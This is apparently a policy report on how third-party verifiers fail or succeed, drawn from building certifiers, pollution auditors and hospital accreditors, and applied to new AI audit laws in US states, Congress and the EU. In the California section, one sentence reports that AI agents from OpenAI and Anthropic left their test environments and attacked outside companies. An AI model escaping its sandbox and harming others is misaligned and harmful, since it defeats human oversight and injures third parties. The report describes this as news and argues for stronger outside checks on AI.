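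According to Laxon, the commission that designed the system also wanted a compulsory guarantee scheme for new houses and considered it integral to the reform. The scheme never came into force.

### How the homes rotted

From the mid-1990s many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes, balconies and no eaves. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, builders covered the timber frame with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often with no gap behind the skin for water to drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Wind drove rain through cracks and joints, and the trapped water rotted the frame.

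Hunn and colleagues saw large sections of framing that had rotted within two years of construction. Builders had often left out flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, even around windows and doors. Large housing companies that used well-tried standard designs generally avoided the problem, although they worked under the same code. This suggests that poor design and workmanship were the immediate causes of the rot.

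Official cost estimates rose sharply. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues assumed that half of the apartments with the new cladding needed repairs at NZ$20,000 each, for a total of NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million for a decade's construction. The NZ Herald reported that a later government paper estimated that 15,000 homes could be damaged and that repairs would cost about NZ$1 billion. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated a cost of NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 homes, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000 homes. That is about NZ$269,000 per home, including legal and other costs, which is more than 13 times the repair cost assumed in 2002.

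Layton, an economist, argues that the reform itself cost much less than NZ$11.3 billion. He converts that figure to 1991 prices, discounts future repairs at 8 percent a year, and subtracts the cost of leaks that would probably have happened under the old rules. After some smaller adjustments, he gets NZ$1.43 billion. He calculates that the reform would have paid for itself if it made building work about 1.8 percent more productive. But he compares discounted repair costs with the undiscounted value of the building work. Discounting both the same way raises the threshold to about 3.5 percent. A gain that large is possible, but Layton says the benefits of innovation are hard to quantify.

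### Certifiers lost their insurance and councils paid

Certifiers needed insurance to work. In October 2002 insurers turned down A1 Certifiers, the second-largest in Auckland, because it had inspected many leak-prone buildings, although it had no relevant claims against it. The regulator had to close the firm, which had 2,500 jobs still under construction. Premiums for Approved Building Certifiers, Auckland's largest, rose from NZ$20,000 to NZ$177,000, according to Laxon and Young. QBE, the last insurer in the market, stopped covering most leak-prone buildings. The exclusions applied retrospectively, so many houses that certifiers had passed five years earlier also lost cover.

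Many developers had already liquidated their companies. Under New Zealand's rule of joint and several liability, anyone partly responsible for a defect can be liable for the full repair bill. Suppose a court holds the builder 60 percent responsible for a NZ$200,000 repair, and the designer and the council 20 percent each. If the builder and the designer have gone out of business, the council has to pay the full NZ$200,000 instead of its NZ$40,000 share.

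Layton writes that councils were often the "last person standing" because they could raise money from local taxes. Under a rescue scheme adopted in 2011, the government and a participating council each paid a quarter of the repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them. If a private certifier had approved the home, the council generally contributed nothing, so the owner received only the government's quarter.

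### How much blame belonged to the certifiers

Many people told the Hunn inquiry that councils and private certifiers were not doing their job. Hunn and colleagues agreed that checking needed to improve but did not consider poor checking a fundamental cause of the leaks, and they found little difference between council inspectors and private certifiers. Both approved drawings that lacked important details, and both relied heavily on product appraisals by BRANZ, the building industry's research association. Inspectors seldom checked walls before the cladding went on, and several said that market fees were too low to pay for that visit. Some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued permits. Competition may therefore have weakened public inspection as well as private.

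The code made inspection harder because it set detailed criteria for structural strength but nothing measurable for keeping water out, so inspectors concentrated on structure. According to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002), the minister responsible, George Hawkins, took comfort from the finding that no building that complied with the code had yet leaked. The finding is close to circular, because a house with rotting walls did not meet the code's requirement that walls keep out damaging water.

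May is harder on the certifiers, whom he calls poorly trained. He describes a "race to the bottom", in which developers could build where the council was lenient and then choose between its inspectors and a private certifier. His wider argument is that New Zealand did not invest enough in holding anyone accountable for results. Under a detailed code, an inspector can at least check that the builder followed the rules, but an outcome-based code removes many of the rules, so someone has to answer for the result.

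Similar leaks occurred in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. May thinks New Zealand's leaks would probably have occurred under its old code too, but that officials would have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis. The race to the bottom is plausible, but comparing leak rates in similar buildings passed by councils and by certifiers would test it better.

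Problems with materials, design and workmanship caused most of the leaks, while a vague building code and weak inspection allowed them to continue. Private certifiers and councils share the blame for the inspections. BRANZ's *Weathertightness* reports that houses less than ten years old still leak, long after councils took back inspections from private certifiers.

The Building Act 2004 allowed private certifiers but required them, like councils, to obtain accreditation and register. Existing certifiers had until 31 May 2006 to apply (New Zealand Legislation, *Building Act 2004*, 2004). A private firm must also show that it can cover any civil liabilities, according to *Legislative requirements of the BCA accreditation scheme*, a guide from the business ministry (MBIE). When Layton wrote, around 2011, 69 councils had registered and no private firms had. The difficulty of getting insurance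 probably did more than accreditation to keep private firms out.

### Approved inspectors and Grenfell Tower

England's Building Act 1984 let developers hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the council. The first approved inspector was part of the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. England's building regulations are outcome-based too. They require a building's external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and government guidance suggests how to achieve this.

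Kensington and Chelsea, a London council, owned Grenfell Tower, and its own building control department approved the refurbishment that added combustible cladding and insulation. No private inspector was involved. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the department had failed to scrutinise the design and materials properly and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. The surveyor in charge was handling too many projects and had not been trained adequately.

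The inquiry still criticised competition, finding that approved inspectors' interest in winning and keeping clients conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competing with them for work had given councils a similar conflict. NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings. Its warranty business gave it some financial interest in sound construction, but evidently not enough to make it speak out.

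### Certificates for dangerous products

Inspectors in England, as in New Zealand, relied on other organisations' certificates for building products. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a private body that manufacturers pay, certified the type of cladding panel used on Grenfell Tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, withheld test results showing that the panels burned much more dangerously when folded into box-like "cassettes" than when riveted flat. The inquiry blamed Arconic for dishonesty and the Board for incompetence. It found that the Board had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously.

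Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. For a fire test in 2014, it added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall, then marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings without disclosing the boards. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, the formerly government-owned laboratory that ran the test, was complicit. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' inspectors, then issued a misleading certificate for the product.

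The national accreditation body had assessed the Board of Agrément, but the inquiry found that the accreditation body relied too much on the organisations it assessed to be candid. In 2001 the government commissioned a large test in which similar cladding burned violently, but it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance.

### The government's response

Parliament changed the system before the inquiry finished. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator, which since October 2023 has controlled building work on residential towers at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose their inspector. Approved inspectors can still check other buildings, but they must register with the regulator. In 2025, the regulator often took far longer than its 12-week target to decide on new towers. Europe's notified bodies have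 had similar delays.

In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. It agreed to create a single construction regulator but did not want that regulator to test and certify products, because the regulator would then be overseeing its own work. The government also set up a panel led by Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed the building rules after the fire, to consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control. In January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a separate body, as a step towards the single regulator.

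| | New Zealand certifiers, 1993–2004 | English approved inspectors | British Board of Agrément |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The owner or developer | The developer, except for tall residential buildings since 2023 | The product's manufacturer |
| Who pays it? | The owner or developer | The developer | The manufacturer |
| What does it check against? | An outcome-based code | Outcome-based regulations, with official guidance | Test results and the building regulations |
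| Who checks the verifier? | The Building Industry Authority | An industry body, then the Building Safety Regulator from 2024 | The national accreditation body |
| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | Homeowners, then taxpayers and any firm still solvent | Residents and building owners, then taxpayers and developers | Residents and building owners, then taxpayers and developers |

### When the harm appears years later

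Concern for its reputation can keep a verifier careful only if customers find out about careless work while the verifier still has business to lose. Suppose a certifier passes 1,000 homes a year and defects take seven years to appear. It will have passed 7,000 homes before the first failure, and until then its record will look the same as a careful rival's. The rival has to charge more for its extra inspections, and a developer who expects to sell the homes within a year has little reason to pay the higher fee.

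The evidence that eventually emerged in New Zealand did not show which certifiers had been careful. Insurers stopped covering A1 Certifiers even though there was no relevant claim against it. The honesty condition assumes that verifiers who do lax work will lose future business, but the threat of losing business gives verifiers no reason to be careful if careful firms lose theirs too.

Licensing certifiers by their results fails for the same reason. A regulator that compared certifiers in 1996 would have found few failures. By the time it could rank them, the results would have reflected inspections done years earlier, and revoking a licence would not have repaired the houses. An AI verifier's record could be out of date in the same way if harm emerged only after developers had replaced the models it checked.

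Part of the delay in New Zealand was avoidable. Hunn and colleagues found that owners kept quiet about leaks to protect the value of their homes, and that confidential settlements hid information that could have prevented further leaks. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also attributes some of the delay to weak feedback from the councils that ran the system.

The regulator could itself have looked for the damage by opening the walls of a random sample of new homes. If one home in ten was leaking, roughly what the 2009 estimate implies, a sample of 30 would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one leaking home. The inspectors would have needed owners willing to let them cut into the walls.

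## Where the verifiers were themselves checked

Governments rarely make the kind of spot check that might have exposed New Zealand's leaking homes early, so there is little direct evidence of how often verifiers miss or hide problems. Two of the best sources are an experiment with pollution auditors in India and repeat inspections of American hospitals.

### Gujarat's ordinary audits

Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. If a factory exceeded pollution limits, the board could close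 it or cut off its electricity.

The board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### What the experiment changed

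For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

For the treated plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. An auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have had about a 90 percent chance of being rechecked at least once.

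The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and in the second year the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### False readings and real pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of untreated plants, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The signs of cheating were clearest in the readings for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 73 percent of these plants were at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and that only 7 percent were above it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If the plants had really been keeping their pollution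 just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors placed 39 percent of plants under the new system in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

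Several audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more pollution at the treated plants than at the untreated ones. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives and checks, and did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at untreated ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping a few very high readings at untreated plants reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

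The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was under half the limit. More honest auditing therefore seems to have reduced pollution mainly where factories expected the board to act on the results.

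Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but say these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-inspection, because every treated plant got all three. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the pay helped. But this was a comparison over time, so something else could have changed at the same time.

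Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depended on the others. Without re-inspection, auditors could have collected the higher fee and still skipped the work. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with some re-inspection. Their argument is plausible, but a legislature that copied only one part of the package would be guessing at its effect.

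In 2015 the Gujarat board adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. There appears to be no comparable published study of the audits' honesty since then. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the people rechecking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

### How Medicare checks hospital accreditors

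American hospitals have a much longer record of re-inspection. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before it can receive payment from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. To show that it meets them, it can have a state agency inspect it or hire a private accreditor. If an approved accreditor passes the hospital, the government treats it as meeting the conditions. About 82 percent of participating hospitals used accreditors in 2021.

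The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit with close ties to the industry it inspects. In 2004 the American Hospital Association (AHA) and the American Medical Association chose 14 of the commission's 29 board members.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has checked accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The state inspectors do not know what the accreditor found. CMS looks for serious deficiencies, which substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or put patients at risk. If the state inspectors report one and the accreditor reported nothing comparable, CMS counts the accreditor's survey as a miss. It then calculates a "disparity rate":

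disparity rate = surveys with a miss / all repeated surveys

The disparity rate can make a poor accreditor look good if few hospitals have serious problems. The Government Accountability Office's *Medicare* (2004) gives the example of an accreditor that overlooks all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79. Its disparity rate would be 18 percent, below the 20 percent at which CMS would then have reviewed an accreditor's approval. Dividing the misses by the number of facilities where state inspectors found a serious deficiency is more informative, and gives a miss rate of 100 percent in this example.

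| Fiscal year and type of facility | Repeated surveys | Serious deficiency found by the state | Missed by the accreditor | Disparity rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002, hospitals (Joint Commission only) | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| 2019, hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| 2020 (first five months), hospitals | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
| 2019, home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

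The figures for 2000 to 2002 are GAO's, and the later ones are based on CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). CMS suspended the repeat surveys in March 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, so no newer figures are available. In 2019, accreditors missed seven out of eight deficient facilities among both hospitals and home health agencies, but the official disparity rate was 42 percent for hospitals and 8 percent for home health agencies.

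Some of the problems the Joint Commission missed were basic. At one Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting and nobody had inspected the fire alarms and extinguishers every year as required. At a Texas hospital, the failures were in how nurses gave drugs and how the hospital supervised temporary nursing staff.

The Joint Commission's disparity rate was above 20 percent in each year from 2000 to 2002, but CMS could not put the Joint Commission on probation or withdraw its approval, because Congress had written its status into law in 1965. Congress removed this status in 2008, as GAO had suggested. That gave CMS more power over the Joint Commission but did not obviously improve its inspections. In 2019, the Joint Commission missed serious deficiencies at 37 of the 43 hospitals (86 percent) where state inspectors found them.

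### The accreditors' objections

The Joint Commission argued in 2004 that the comparison was unfair because a hospital can change between two visits, state inspectors may interpret the rules differently, and the count ignores deficiencies that the accreditor found and the state did not. GAO replied that hospitals may have fixed those deficiencies before the state inspectors arrived. CMS also asked experts to judge whether each missed deficiency had probably existed at the time of the first visit, and discussed disputed cases with the Joint Commission.

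The state inspectors are an imperfect standard of comparison. Between 2000 and 2002, they found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of the hospitals they re-inspected in California, Illinois and Ohio, fewer than 10 percent in Florida and New York, and none in Louisiana. Hospitals probably do not differ that much between states. GAO thought state inspectors missed serious problems too.

CMS also counts a survey as a miss if the accreditor overlooked any serious deficiency that state inspectors found, even if it found four out of five. Counting individual deficiencies is fairer to the accreditor, but by that measure the Joint Commission still missed 167 of 241 deficiencies, or 69 percent, between 2000 and 2002.

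About half of those 167 concerned the hospital building, including fire safety, where the Joint Commission relied partly on hospitals' self-assessments. But in 2019 the Joint Commission's disparity rate was higher for health and safety conditions, at 31 percent, than for the building, at 23 percent.

The accreditors' true miss rate is therefore uncertain, but the two groups of inspectors agree so rarely that at least one must be unreliable. The figures also do not show that being paid by hospitals caused the accreditors' misses, because there is no similar group of accreditors that hospitals do not pay.

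### Consulting and the end of repeat surveys

Some accreditors also sell advice to the hospitals they accredit, including practice inspections called mock surveys. CMS began to investigate after a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In February 2024, CMS proposed barring accreditors from selling consulting to a facility before its first accreditation survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint, according to the agency's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026).

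CMS published the final rule in June 2026, to take effect a year later. The rule bans mock surveys before a facility's first accreditation, according to MyChesCo's *CMS Expands Oversight of Healthcare Accreditors in Final Rule*. Accreditors that sell consulting must also have policies that separate it from their inspections, according to ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). The AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, says the rule completely bans consulting for accredited clients, but CMS (2026) mentions only "certain limitations". Accreditors can therefore probably still earn money from both inspections and consulting, as Arthur Andersen did from auditing and consulting at Enron, though with more restrictions.

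The same rule phases out the repeat surveys. State inspectors will instead accompany accreditors and watch them work, which the AHA says will reduce the burden on hospitals. Joint visits also resolve the objection about timing, since both teams see the hospital on the same day. An accreditor that scores badly will have to publish a plan to improve.

However, accreditors will know they are being watched. GAO warned in 2004 that inspectors may work more carefully under observation, as it had noticed in earlier work on nursing homes. In Gujarat, the second checks were informative because auditors did not know which of their readings the colleges would repeat. CMS could have kept a few repeat surveys alongside the joint visits. Without them, it will lose its best measure of what accreditors miss when they work alone.

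### Car testers, factory auditors and carbon offsets

Vehicle-emission tests provide better evidence on competition. In many American states, private garages test cars for pollution and drivers choose the garage. A lenient test benefits the driver but exposes other people to more pollution. Thomas Hubbard found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) that Californian drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

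In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete. The study was observational, and areas with many garages may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But the pattern fits Hubbard's finding about what drivers want.

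In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may have better conditions, so payment may not explain the whole difference. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the same person had audited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training.

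Carbon offsets are credits for projects that developers say reduce emissions, for example by protecting a forest. Auditors, usually hired by the developers, check these claims. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in *Science* in 2025 that auditing cannot fix this market. They pointed out that auditors had approved many projects whose benefits researchers later found to be exaggerated.

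Carbon offsets are harder to check than factory emissions because an auditor has to estimate what would have happened without the project. If nobody knows how many trees a landowner would otherwise have cut down, a second auditor cannot show that the first was wrong. Better incentives for auditors would therefore probably help less with offsets than they did in Gujarat.

### Payment, competition and re-inspection

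| | Gujarat's ordinary audits | Gujarat's treated plants | Accredited hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The hospital |
| Who pays it? | The factory | A central fund | The hospital |
| What does it check against? | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Standards at least as strict as Medicare's |
| Who checks the verifier? | The pollution control board, though seldom in practice | Engineering colleges | CMS and state inspectors |
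| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | People exposed to the pollution | People exposed to the pollution | Patients, then the hospital |

Competition for clients probably makes verifiers more lenient when the client wants a pass and other people bear the harm. The evidence from emission tests supports this more strongly than the evidence on credit ratings, which is mixed. Verifiers also tend to be more lenient when the client pays them, but no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of who pays.

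Re-inspection probably helps even when the client still pays the verifier, since company auditors subject to government inspection did better work than similar auditors who were not. But it needs to have consequences for the verifiers. Medicare re-inspected hospitals for decades while accreditors kept missing most of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors found. For much of that time CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had no power to penalise the largest accreditor. In Gujarat, the second checks began to affect auditors' pay within a year.

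One California proposal would have the state assign verifiers for AI. State assignment is only one part of the Gujarat package, and there is no good measurement of how well it works without the other parts.

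## AI verification in law: the American states, Congress and the European Union

The AI laws passed so far mostly let the developer choose and pay its verifier, as Gujarat did before the experiment. They differ in what the verifier must check, who can read its findings and whether a developer must hire one.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies above the compute and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

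The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a safety framework explaining how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer decides for itself what level of capability counts as dangerous.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with these duties, which include following its own framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that experts will spend 100 hours trying to get advice on biological weapons from each new model. If they spend only 60, the auditor can report that, but it does not have to judge whether 100 hours would have been enough.

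The Act sets few requirements for auditors. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy that has no settled meaning for frontier AI. It must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm might qualify if it had once hired a consultant with that expertise.

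The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not mention consulting, so an auditor could perhaps also sell advice to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron. Illinois does not license or register auditors, and no public body has to re-inspect their work.

In Illinois, developers must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what they publish. But they can forbid it to take notes or copy documents and require it to read everything on their premises. These limits make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they could also make the auditor's work hard to check. Government inspectors check financial auditors largely by reading their working papers, and an AI auditor under these limits might have few.

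The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can first make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. State officials receive the same redacted copy. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests. Its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the Act gives officials no clear right to do so.

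Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety and audit duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03 percent of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it $300 million. The state's emergency management agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement of its ownership and contact details or to correct false information in it. The Act does not give victims a new right to sue, nor does it protect developers that pass an audit. Developers must share the cost of administering the Act, so the state could use their payments to hire technical staff.

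### How California's liability shield shrank

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators then replaced the text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models.

In that version, a certificate was an affirmative defence. If a certified model hurt someone, the developer could defeat the claim by proving it had the certificate, even if it had been careless. A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would have been a much smaller advantage, because the victim could still win by proving carelessness, which victims usually have to do anyway.

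The final text is even weaker. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer could probably have presented such an audit in court without the new law.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version of the bill that would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for going well beyond it. Legislators later dropped the commission and the duty to write standards. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, although some commentators had reported in August that it had failed.

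Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. Developers may pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

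The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it gives those that do little advantage in court. The stronger reason to hire one may be commercial. The analysis on Mondaq advises investors to ask questions when a company has no audit record, so investors could come to expect audits.

### California's register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors (CalMatters, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The agency publishes each auditor's name, qualifications and procedures, and collects complaints. The law requires auditors to assign people with the necessary skills, but the agency does not test auditors before registering them.

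A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only tests whether a model can break into computer networks would apparently not have to register.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not review its own work, which limits the advice it can sell to clients. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had a significant role in what the audit covers. People may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the developer for a year afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. They can therefore accept a job there the day after they finish, and developers pay well enough to make this tempting.

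Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Their licensing board, not the agency, investigates complaints against them.

The auditor gives its report to the developer that hired it, and the law does not require either of them to send it to the state. The agency can investigate a complaint and remove an auditor from the register, but few people outside the developer will have read the report, so it is unclear who would notice if it were too lenient. Complaints are most likely to come from whistleblowers, and the law bars audit firms from retaliating against employees who report the firm.

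### California's November proposals

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register during 2027, more than a year early. The order came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom also asked for advice on stricter measures, including placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

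The agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets, was one of its four expert advisers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, as in a regulatory market, and developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment.

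The state would license the IVOs and could revoke a licence for a lack of independence or expertise. UA.News reports that IVOs would have enough access to test the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, officials receive a version that the developer has edited.

The report also recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told state senators that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment would ease that pressure, though a developer could still hinder an evaluator by delaying access.

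Developers would apparently still pay for the work, and a surcharge on their fees would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The state would also gain the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could then challenge the order in court.

All of this requires legislation. Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bill.

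### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme in 2026 that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organisations. Participation is voluntary. According to Fathom, which supports the programme, a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence if it is sued. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

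Careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so a lower rate of harm among verified companies would not show that verification had made them safer. The evaluation will be more useful if a second team repeats a random sample of the checks to estimate how often the IVOs missed something.

It is less clear what the IVOs will check. Fathom describes standards for reducing risk and preventing harm. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier version of the pilot described a check on compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. These are different checks, because a company could comply with every privacy law and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks.

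Virginia's legislators considered a draft bill under which a state agency would have licensed IVOs (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but they passed an act ordering a study instead. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires the commission to examine existing standards, practice in other states and the cost of a scheme. If the commission favours a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could manage it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026 but does not seem to be public yet.

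### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The bill would create two kinds of check. Every large frontier developer would hire an auditor each year to certify that it had followed its own published framework, much as in Illinois. The largest would also need continuing assessments by a licensed IVO. Policy Gradients, a think-tank publication that supports the bill, explains that the IVO would judge whether the framework, if followed, was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, the auditor would check that experts had spent 100 hours testing for help with biological weapons,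 and the IVO would decide whether 100 hours was enough.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the revenue threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the IVOs under rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough. That monitoring is a sensible precaution, since Europe tightened its medical device rules before it knew how many certifiers would qualify. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom.

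The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order, with criminal charges for wilful violations.

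In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. That would probably block most of California's November proposals. It is less clear whether it would block Illinois's audit duty, which is already law but does not start until 2028. Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law, since its Act lets officials accept compliance with federal rules instead if those rules include equivalent independent audits.

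In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### External evaluation in Europe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose their risks. That is fair for the Act itself, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but does not require outside evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

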